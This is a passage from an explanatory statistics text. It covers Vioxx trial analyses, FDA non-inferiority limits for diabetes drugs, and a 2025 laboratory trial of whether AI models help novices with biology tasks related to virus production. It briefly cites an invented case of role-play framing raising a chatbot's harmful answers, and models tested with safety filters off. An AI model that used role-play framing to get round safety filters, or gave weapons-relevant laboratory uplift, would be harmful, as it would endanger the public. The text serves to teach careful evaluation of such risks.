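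Merck stood by the 18-month claim. CNNMoney's *Medical journal publishes Vioxx correction* (2006) quotes Peter Kim, the president of its research laboratories, as saying that the correction "did not change the data in the Approve study or its results". He was right that the data had not changed. A p-value of 0.07 also does not show that the relative risk was constant, and some reporters made the opposite mistake to Merck's by assuming that it did. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, for example, reported that the correction revealed a raised risk throughout treatment. The journal's statistical consultant was more careful, and wrote that one could not conclude from the data that a course shorter than 18 months is safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006).

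Merck's defence would have been incomplete even if the p-value of 0.01 had stood. A significant interaction is evidence that the relative risk was higher later than earlier. A drug that raises the risk by half at first and quadruples it later could produce the same result. To show that short-term use is safe, Merck needed a low upper confidence limit on the early relative risk, but the limit was 2.15.

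### Events after the last dose

The main analysis stopped counting a patient's events 14 days after the last dose, so a heart attack a month after stopping was not counted. Before the trial ended, 32% of patients on rofecoxib had stopped taking it, compared with 25% on placebo. High blood pressure led 25 patients on rofecoxib and seven on placebo to stop. The consultant, Stephen Lagakos, warned that these early departures may have biased the estimates, HealthDay reported. When the investigators included later events, the two groups' curves began to separate after four to six months, according to a letter to the journal from the cardiologist Steven Nissen. A second HealthDay story noted that this early gap was not significant.

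The later events came from a follow-up of patients after they had stopped treatment. Merck (2006) announced the first results from it on 11 May, under a headline that the study "suggests no added risk after stopping Vioxx". In the follow-up period, 28 former rofecoxib patients had a confirmed event, against 16 who had taken the placebo. The relative risk was 1.64, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 3.04, so the data were compatible with a tripled risk. The text under the headline stated more accurately that the data were insufficient to conclude that the risk had increased. Nissen, in Michigan Public's *Study: Health Risk Remains a Year After Quitting Vioxx* (2006), took the same counts as proof that the risk persists. Like the headline, that claim is too strong, although it matches the direction of the best estimate.

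The final analysis of the trial, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a narrower set of outcomes, mainly heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes. It counted 59 patients with such an event on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time, and the researchers concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk that persists for a year after patients stop taking the drug. HealthDay reported that they also said the numbers were too small to show in detail when the risk begins and ends.

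A second trial gives more direct evidence on short-term use. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues (2007), in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,300 patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The trial ended early because Merck withdrew the drug, so half of the rofecoxib patients took it for 7.4 months or less. Fifteen patients on rofecoxib and six on placebo had a confirmed cardiovascular event, a relative risk of 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86). Adjusting for other heart risks barely changed the estimate, to 2.41 (0.93 to 6.26), but it was no longer statistically significant. Kerr and colleagues warned that the trial lacked the power to compare risks by length of treatment.

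If we combine the unadjusted result with the first 18 months of APPROVe, much as we combined the right-turn studies, the relative risk is about 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.5. This is only a rough guide, since the patients differed between the trials and a few in the second trial took the drug for more than 18 months. An early increase in risk looks more likely than not, but we can't tell from these two trials how large it was.

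### Comparing effects instead of labels

Merck's announcement of 11 May also split the trial at 18 months and included events after patients had stopped treatment. The relative risk was 1.27 (0.71 to 2.25) in the early period and 2.22 (1.32 to 3.73) afterwards. The later relative risk is 1.75 times the earlier one, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.8 and a p-value of 0.16, which gives little reason to think that the relative risk changed. Only the later result is significant, but that difference is not good evidence that the risk began at 18 months.

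The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this error in a 2006 paper whose title states that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant. The linguist Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, noted that students and experienced researchers still routinely make the mistake.

A post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”…*, gives an example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is statistically significant (p = 0.012) and the second is far from significant. The standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The difference of 15 is therefore only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, and two experiments with the same true effect could easily differ by that much.

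This objection differs from the familiar one that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold. In a later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compared p-values of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, and 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. They correspond to estimates about 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, they would again differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Moving the threshold would not help, because the mistake is comparing p-values instead of effects.

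### Before and after a safety measure

The same arithmetic applies to measures meant to remove a harm. In this invented example, a company finds that presenting a request as role-play raises its chatbot's rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. The company adds a safety filter and repeats the test. Role-play now raises the rate by 4 points, with the same standard error. Only the first result is significant, so the company announces that the filter has eliminated the problem.

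The table gives the intervals for this test, and for one with four times as much data and the same estimates.

| Contrast | Estimate | 95% interval | With four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the filter | 10 | 4.1 to 15.9 | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| Harm after the filter | 4 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Reduction | 6 | −2.3 to 14.3 | 1.8 to 10.2 |

The company needs the last row to claim that the filter *reduced* the harm. The standard error of the reduction is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The 6-point reduction is therefore about 1.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.16). The filter may well work, and the best estimate is that it removes 60% of the harm, but the test has not shown that it removes any. This calculation assumes that the company used separate sets of prompts before and after adding the filter. If it used the same prompts, it should compare the results prompt by prompt,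 which usually gives a smaller standard error.

According to the middle row, the remaining harm could be as much as 9.9 points, almost exactly what the company measured before it added the filter. Ideally, the company would have set a limit on the remaining harm before the test, as regulators do for some drugs.

With four times the data, the company could say with some confidence that the filter reduced the harm. But the interval for the remaining harm would exclude zero, which contradicts the company's announcement. Even an estimate of exactly zero after the filter would be consistent with nearly three extra harmful answers in every hundred.

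## Diabetes drugs: a regulator's limit on the harm that could remain

In December 2008 the FDA set such a limit for new drugs for type 2 diabetes, a disease in which blood sugar stays too high. Until then, companies only had to show that a drug lowered blood sugar, according to American Medical News (2009). Lower blood sugar reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. But most people with type 2 diabetes die of heart disease or stroke, and a drug that lowers blood sugar can still harm the heart.

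### The dispute over rosiglitazone

This possibility became a public dispute over rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who had criticised the counting of events in the rofecoxib trial, and his colleague Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 rosiglitazone trials. They could do so because a 2004 court settlement had obliged the company to post its trial results online (Medical Xpress, 2010). Their paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007), reported more heart attacks among patients on the drug. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98 (Kazi, 2007, *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*). The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was higher, at 1.64, but was not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74.

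NEJM Clinician noted that the trials covered nearly 28,000 patients, but only about 0.6% had a heart attack and 0.3% died of cardiovascular causes. With so few events, a handful more or fewer could have moved the lower confidence limit from 1.03 to below 1.

In its defence, GlaxoSmithKline relied on RECORD, a randomised trial that compared rosiglitazone with two older types of diabetes drug, metformin and sulfonylureas. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which can affect the symptoms they report and investigate. Sulfonylureas also carry a special warning about cardiovascular deaths because of a 1970 trial, so a drug could match them and still be harmful. The full results of RECORD came out in 2009, after the FDA had acted, and did not settle the matter. The agency's advisers were still discussing the trial at a meeting on rosiglitazone in July 2010, according to Health Imaging's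 *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*.

FDA (2018) lists other reasons for the agency's concern, including muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that never reached the market. In its early trials, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a relative risk of 2.23 (1.07 to 4.66). The relative risk for each of the three outcomes separately was above 2.1, but none was significant, so someone who tested them one at a time could have reported each result as reassuring.

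In July 2008 the agency asked a panel of outside advisers whether companies should have to run long-term heart trials even when a drug had shown no sign of harm. The panel voted 14 to 2 in favour, as Peck (2008) reported in *FDA Advisers Call for Cardiovascular-Safety Assessment of New Diabetes Drugs*. It wanted companies to rule out harm, but not necessarily to show a benefit.

### What the FDA asked for

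The result was FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies. It said a company should show that its drug "will not result in an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk", but did not ask for proof that the drug adds no risk. The test was the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio (also called the relative risk).

Before applying for approval, a company had to get this upper limit below 1.8, if necessary by running an extra safety trial. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to bring the limit below 1.3. If the limit was already below 1.3, the company would generally not need a further trial.

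The agency added that it would not be reassured by an estimate of 1.5, even with an upper limit below 1.8. The confidence interval for a ratio extends by the same factor above and below the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 with an upper limit of 1.8 has a lower limit of 1.25. Such a study would have put an upper limit on the harm while also showing that the harm was real.

### Who has to prove what

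The FDA's rule is a *non-inferiority test*, much like the one Harshman wanted for crashes. (An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction.) The null hypothesis is that the drug multiplies the risk by 1.8 or more. The company counts the events in each group, calculates the risk ratio and its interval, and rejects this hypothesis if the whole interval lies below 1.8. A drug that really multiplied the risk by 1.8 would pass about 2.5% of the time.

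In an ordinary test for a difference, a company that wants a non-significant result does best to collect little data. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the drug is unacceptably harmful, so a company with little data will probably fail.

The FDA was reviewing alogliptin when it issued the guidance, and the drug's main trials had produced only 18 relevant events among 4,702 patients. Suppose that these had split nine to nine between two groups of equal size. The risk ratio would be exactly 1, and its interval, calculated as for the Virginia crashes, would run from 0.40 to 2.52. This result is as far from statistical significance as possible, but it fails the FDA's limit because the upper end of the interval is above 1.8. An even split would fail for any total of 44 events or fewer.

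The table compares the two tests for a harmless drug and for one that raises the risk by half. The figures are approximate and assume groups of equal size.

| Events in the trial | Harmless drug: non-significant | Harmful drug: non-significant | Harmless drug: limit below 1.8 | Harmful drug: limit below 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 6% |
| 40 | 95% | 75% | 46% | 8% |
| 122 | 95% | 39% | 90% | 17% |

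With 18 events, the test for a difference hardly distinguishes the two drugs. The non-inferiority test blocks most harmful drugs at every trial size in the table, but in small trials it also blocks most harmless ones, which gives companies a reason to run bigger trials. In EXAMINE, a trial of alogliptin, an early analysis of 83 events gave an upper limit of 1.5 on a stricter 99.5% interval, which was low enough to meet the requirement for approval. The final analysis of 621 events gave a ratio of 0.96, with an upper limit of 1.16 on a 98% interval.

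### How many events a company needs

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of events, and much less on the number of patients. If D events are split about equally between two groups of the same size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(2/D + 2/D), or 2/√D.

Suppose that the drug is harmless, so the true ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Estimates from repeated trials would scatter around 0, and 90% of them would be less than 1.28 standard errors above it. The upper limit of the interval is another 1.96 standard errors higher. For a 90% chance of passing, the distance from 0 to the logarithm of the permitted limit M therefore has to be 3.24 standard errors:

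ln M = 3.24 × 2/√D, which gives D = 42.03/(ln M)²

(The 42.03 comes from unrounded values.) For a limit of 1.8, ln M is 0.588 and D is 122. For 1.3, ln M is 0.262 and D is 611. A set of FDA slides that opens with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018) has the same numbers. It also lists the highest estimate that would still pass and the amount of follow-up needed if 3% of patients have an event each year.

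| Limit | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

Tightening the limit from 1.3 to 1.1 requires more than seven times as many events, and for a drug with no effect on the heart, the number required grows without bound as the limit approaches 1.

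A drug that does some harm can also pass. With 611 events, a drug that truly raises the risk by 10% has a slightly better than even chance of meeting the limit of 1.3, and one that raises it by 15% has about a one-in-three chance.

### Saxagliptin and heart failure

In early trials of saxagliptin, a drug in the same family as alogliptin, 23 of 3,356 patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event, against 17 of 1,251 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 0.52, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.0, so saxagliptin seemed to halve the risk. The interval was below both of the FDA's limits. But the patients were fairly young, few had heart disease, and the investigators had not collected heart events systematically. Passing a non-inferiority test does not correct for these weaknesses in the data.

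*Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reported a much larger trial, SAVOR-TIMI 53. The investigators randomly assigned 16,492 patients in 26 countries, who had cardiovascular disease or were at risk of it, to saxagliptin or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. They followed the patients for a median of 2.1 years. The main outcome was a heart attack, an ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) or death from cardiovascular causes. A committee that did not know who was taking the drug judged each case.

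| Outcome | Saxagliptin (8,280 patients) | Placebo (8,212 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 613 | 609 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Heart attack | 265 | 278 | 0.95 (0.80 to 1.12) |
| Ischemic stroke | 157 | 141 | 1.11 (0.88 to 1.39) |
| Death from any cause | 420 | 378 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 289 | 228 | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |

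The main outcome easily met the limit of 1.3. The apparent halving of risk did not reappear, but the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

A carelessly run trial can make a drug more likely to pass a test like this, because when patients stop taking the drug, the two groups become more alike and the ratio moves towards 1. In SAVOR, 18% of patients stopped saxagliptin early, so Scirica and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting only events during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. The ratio was 1.03 (0.91 to 1.17), which still passes.

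Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was not part of the main outcome, and the FDA had not named it in the guidance. Over two years, about seven more patients per thousand were hospitalized for heart failure on saxagliptin than on placebo. Neither heart failure nor stroke would have met the limit of 1.3 on its own, because the upper ends of their confidence intervals were 1.51 and 1.39, even though stroke is one of the three components of the main outcome. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, a review of the large diabetes trials, found that the trials had good power for their main outcomes but not always for individual ones.

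Scirica and colleagues also reported a broader outcome that added heart failure, unstable angina (chest pain that signals a threatened heart attack) and procedures to reopen heart arteries, but it did not reveal the problem either. Its hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11). The extra heart failure made little difference to a total of about 2,100 patients, much as crashes during right turns on red had made little difference to the total for all crashes in Virginia.

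The investigators had not expected the heart failure result, and warned that it might be a false positive because they had tested many outcomes. Holm's correction across the 11 outcomes in the same table would raise its p-value from 0.007 to about 0.08. The result from EXAMINE deserves more weight than this correction, because its hazard ratio of 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58), though non-significant, is close to the SAVOR estimate. In EXAMINE, 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo went into hospital with heart failure. On the other hand, FDA staff did not list heart failure as a concern in the large trial of sitagliptin, another drug in the family. *Heart failure, saxagliptin, and diabetes mellitus* (2014), a later analysis of SAVOR, found the greatest increase in risk among patients with previous heart failure, kidney disease or high levels of a hormone that signals strain on the heart.

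Scirica and colleagues concluded that saxagliptin neither raised nor lowered the rate of ischemic events (those caused by blocked arteries), and that it raised admissions for heart failure. Other accounts were less careful. An article in MDedge credited the drug with "robustly statistically proven cardiovascular safety" and then reported the 27% increase in heart failure, which is a cardiovascular disease. The FDA's background document for 2018 says that all eight large trials completed under the guidance "demonstrated no excess cardiovascular risk". In fact, they showed that any excess in the main outcome was below 30%.

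Two other harms were found only in the large trials. Damage to the retina affected 50 patients on semaglutide and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.76 (1.11 to 2.78), and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations. The bound on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths did not cover either harm, but the size of the trials made both easier to find.

### Were 1.8 and 1.3 the right limits?

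Most of the 2008 panel thought an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, and 1.3 is in the middle of that range. The FDA did not explain in its guidance how it chose 1.3 or 1.8. The limit of 1.8 looks like a compromise to avoid delaying new drugs, because a company could meet it with a fifth of the events needed for 1.3 and sell the drug while a larger trial continued.

*Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, explains how researchers set the margin when they test whether a new treatment works nearly as well as an old one. They estimate how much better the old treatment is than a placebo, then decide how much of that advantage they could accept losing. A safety trial against a placebo has no such advantage to start from. The FDA's general guidance on non-inferiority trials gives no recommendations for using them to assess safety.

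Regulators still have to judge how much harm is tolerable. If 3% of patients have an event each year, a risk ratio of 1.3 means nine extra events per thousand patients a year, and 1.8 means 24. Whether nine is acceptable depends on what the drug does for patients and on what else they could take. No calculation could produce these limits or any others, so they were arbitrary in that sense, but companies knew them before seeing their data.

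Stating the limit as a ratio also makes the test harder to pass when few patients have events, because fewer events widen the interval. If the limit is instead a difference in percentage points, a study can pass more easily when events are rare in both groups. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that adjusting margins to the observed event rates changed the outcome of one in four trials.

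The more practical complaint was cost. SAVOR alone involved 788 sites and more than 33,000 patient-years. By 2018, the agency had a decade of data and no sign that the new drugs raised the risk of the main outcome. Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018) describes experts arguing over whether the trials were still worthwhile. A medical director at the insurer Aetna argued in the managed care journal AJMC that cost was the drawback of continuing the trials in their existing form.

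Defenders replied that the trials had changed medicine. In LEADER, the trial of liraglutide, 13.0% of patients on the drug had a main-outcome event, against 14.9% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97). Trials of empagliflozin, canagliflozin and semaglutide also found reductions. AJMC reported that the cardiologist Mikhail Kosiborod credited the large trials with new treatment guidelines for patients with both diabetes and heart disease. This is a good argument for large trials, but not for any particular limit. A trial with 611 events also has nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in risk, so companies sometimes found a benefit in trials they had run to limit how large a harm could remain undetected.

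FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that the advisers called the assessments "incredibly impactful" but disagreed about the limits. Most wanted to replace the two-step system, and many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. They voted 10 to 9 that companies should still have to exclude an unacceptable risk for every new drug, even one with no warning sign. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributes the close vote more to a confusing question than to real disagreement.

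### The 2020 revision

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance, including both limits, and issued a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), for public comment. The agency explained that none of the large trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, and that its advisers preferred to require trials after approval only when a drug had shown signs of a problem.

The draft recommends minimum amounts of testing in place of a maximum risk. Before approval, a drug's main trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years of experience, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two. The trials should include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65, and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease. This broadens the search for harms beyond heart attacks and strokes. If a particular concern arises, the FDA may still ask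 a company to collect enough events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk", but the draft does not put a number on that risk.

The precision of a risk estimate from 4,000 patient-years depends on how often patients have events. Suppose the comparison group is equally large and the measured ratio is exactly 1. If 1% of patients have an event each year, the trials will produce about 80 events and an upper limit of 1.55. At half that rate, about the rate in alogliptin's early trials, there will be 40 events and an upper limit of 1.86, which is too high for approval under the 2008 rule.

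## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took extra precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers call such help *uplift* and measure it by comparing people who are given access to an AI model with people who are not.

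The early trials tested written work. In 2024 the think tank RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan a biological attack with or without an AI model, and neither found a significant difference. In OpenAI's trial, average accuracy scores out of ten were 0.88 points higher with the model among 50 biologists with doctorates, and 0.25 points higher among 50 students. But a plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, and trials in real laboratories were rare and very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos with ten novices.

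Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from the three companies, with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions on how to reach them.

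The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence, a simplified model of how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed all three.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Each participant had a pseudonym, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The researchers registered the trial before it began. They also registered the statistical analysis before they learned who had used AI, so they could not choose a test to suit the results.

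### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was high (0.759) because the test was one-sided, for improvement only, and the group with AI did slightly worse.

Success in this trial counts as potential harm, so the upper limit of the interval matters most. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would raise that to about 17%.

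This figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if 6.6% were exact, when that rate comes from only five successes. If 17% of novices with AI really succeeded, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would be only about 0.2%. A 2.62-fold increase fits the counts better if the true rates are lower, at about 3% without AI and 8% with it. Hong and colleagues also give an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference between the groups. Adding 6.9 points to 6.6% gives an upper limit of 13.5% for the success rate with AI. Both intervals include a doubling, to 13.2%.

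### The floor effect

When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a study has little chance of showing whether one group has an advantage, a problem known as a *floor effect*. The trial had only nine successes, five of them without AI, so the ratio between the groups was unstable. Two more successes with AI would have turned a 21% fall into an 18% rise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, makes the same point, that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The group with AI would have needed 13 successes for a statistically significant increase over the group without it.

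Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, and they sized the trial to have 90% power to detect that difference. Based on the pilot, they also expected 58.5% of people without AI to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%. Using the success rate they observed, the researchers estimated that the trial had 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them.

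The number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling follows from the two success rates. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, it is:

n = 6.18 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066², or about 250

The two products in brackets measure how much the outcomes vary within each group, and the denominator is the square of the difference to detect. The factor 6.18 combines the strictness of the test with the required power, and is (1.64 + 0.84)² calculated from the unrounded values. For a two-sided test, the factor is 7.85, the square of the 2.8 standard errors used earlier, and the trial would need about 320 people per group. At the success rate the researchers had expected, 68 per group would have been enough to detect a doubling with the one-sided test. Because of the floor effect, the trial had less than a third of the participants it needed.

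The result is still evidence against a large effect on the success rate. The counts are about 2.6 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and about seven times as likely under no effect as under a tripling, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that suits it best. Someone who expected AI to triple the success rate should now doubt it, but the trial is only a weak reason for someone who expected a doubling to change their mind.

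### The separate tasks

More people completed the individual tasks, so these results are less noisy.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
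| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells in culture, where 68.8% of novices succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Almost all of the values in the confidence interval are increases.

A second analysis of the cell culture task was statistically significant. This *per-protocol* analysis covered only the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a ratio of 1.28 (1.02 to 1.62) with p = 0.025. The estimate had barely moved from 1.25, so the change from non-significant to significant means little. Leaving people out can also bias the comparison. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but those who stay to the end may differ in ways that depend on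 whether they had AI. Cell culture was also one of several tasks tested without correction for multiple comparisons, which the researchers justified by saying that each task reflects a distinct skill.

The results on speed give some further support. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to eleven days, and typically needed fewer attempts.

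Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks, all except handling liquids, into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a few good early performances can put a group ahead on several steps. In the researchers' statistical model, which counts each person's furthest step once per task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

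The tasks also affected one another, because participants chose which to attempt and had to succeed at cell culture before trying to produce the virus. If AI helped more people grow cells, it also gave more people the chance to try virus production. The higher success rate at that stage therefore does not show that AI gave useful advice about producing viruses.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible size of the effect before the data come in. It multiplies each probability by how probable the data would be if the effect were that size, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This produces the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each size of effect given the data. A range that holds 95% of this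 probability is a 95% *credible interval*.

Unlike a confidence interval, the credible interval supports the more natural statement that the effect has a 95% probability of being inside it, but only if we accept the prior and the model.

A simple calculation uses only the primary outcome, which was completing the core sequence. Suppose that, before the trial, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally probable in each group. Four of the 77 participants with AI and five of the 76 without it succeeded, which gives a 36% probability that AI raises the chance of success.

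In the researchers' model, the same probability is 78%. The estimated ratio is 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the ratio in the raw counts was 0.79. The difference comes mainly from *partial pooling*, in which the model estimates the effect on each task partly from that task and partly from the others. The good results for cell culture therefore raise the estimates for the other tasks. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

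The model can also predict the effect on a "typical" task of this kind that nobody in the trial attempted. The paper's abstract reports this prediction as a 1.42-fold increase, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as for the primary outcome, but this is a coincidence, since the primary outcome was the completion of three real tasks rather than performance on a single hypothetical one.

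Pooling makes sense when each task has few successes. But the researchers chose this model after seeing the results, and others might have made different choices, such as leaving out liquid handling, which was a warm-up, or counting only the three core tasks. Pooling also relies on the effects of AI on different tasks being related, and five tasks are too few to check this well. Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The best model scored −309.0, and a version that shared no information between tasks scored −310.8, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer pooling. The researchers report that the models gave broadly similar estimates of the overall effect but different estimates for individual tasks.

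Like a confidence interval, a credible interval that includes 1 does not rule out an effect. This one allows anything from a fall of a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. An increase is more likely than a fall, so it would be a mistake to cite the pooled result as evidence that AI does not help.

### "Did not substantially increase"

According to the abstract, mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but were associated with a small gain in performance. Whether the first claim is right depends on how large an increase counts as substantial, and the researchers set no margin in advance.

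They had designed the trial to find an increase of 21.6 percentage points, and the interval excludes any increase above 6.9 points. The sentence is correct if "substantial" means the effect they had expected or the 15-point increase that forecasters predicted, described below. But the trial does not support the sentence if doubling the number of novices who can complete the work counts as substantial. That meaning is reasonable for a rare and dangerous skill, because doubling a small percentage of a large number of people could add many who are capable of harm.

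The best argument for the researchers' wording is that several results agree. The primary outcome excludes very large effects, the pooled analysis makes an increase above 2.6 times improbable, and the gains on individual tasks were mostly small. The researchers also acknowledge that the trial was underpowered and warn that few successes in either group "limit informativeness".

Some other limitations they report concern what the trial measured. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The DNA task was easier than its real equivalent, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. These simplifications probably raised success in both groups, but it is hard to tell how they affected the difference between the groups. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never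 uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

They also wrote that participants who used AI more did not perform better, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. Heavier users were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in use was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data neither establish a benefit from heavier use nor rule out a large one. Hindustan Times repeated the claim without the interval.

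### How others reported it

Active Site's own summary has some of the most careful wording. In it, Active Site reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect and says that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample. But straight after the success rates of 5% and 7%, the summary gives a likely range for uplift of 0.69 to 2.4 times. A reader would naturally assume that this range came from those two rates, but it matches the pooled model's range for the core sequence and is much narrower than the interval calculated from the rates.

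*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also reported only what the trial found, that AI did not significantly improve completion of the full workflow. In May 2026 Hindustan Times wrote that AI "provided no significant uplift". It gave the counts, so readers could see how few people had succeeded, but it didn't give the interval. Readers who don't know the statistical meaning of "significant" may take the phrase to mean that any uplift was too small to matter.

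Two of the trial's authors drew different lessons in the same article. Joe Torres, talking about the difference between the groups, thought the findings should temper concern about people without a scientific background. Luca Righetti, talking about the success rate in both groups, thought people should not dismiss the fact that some novices had succeeded at all. In its account of the trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is also cautious about the difference. It says the risk now looks lower than most experts had thought from AI's scores on written tests, but that such trials may underestimate what people could do with AI outside them.

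Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 with a record of accurate forecasts ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, and superforecasters 8% and 16%. The superforecasters' figure for the group with AI was too high, but the trial did not rule out the doubling they predicted.

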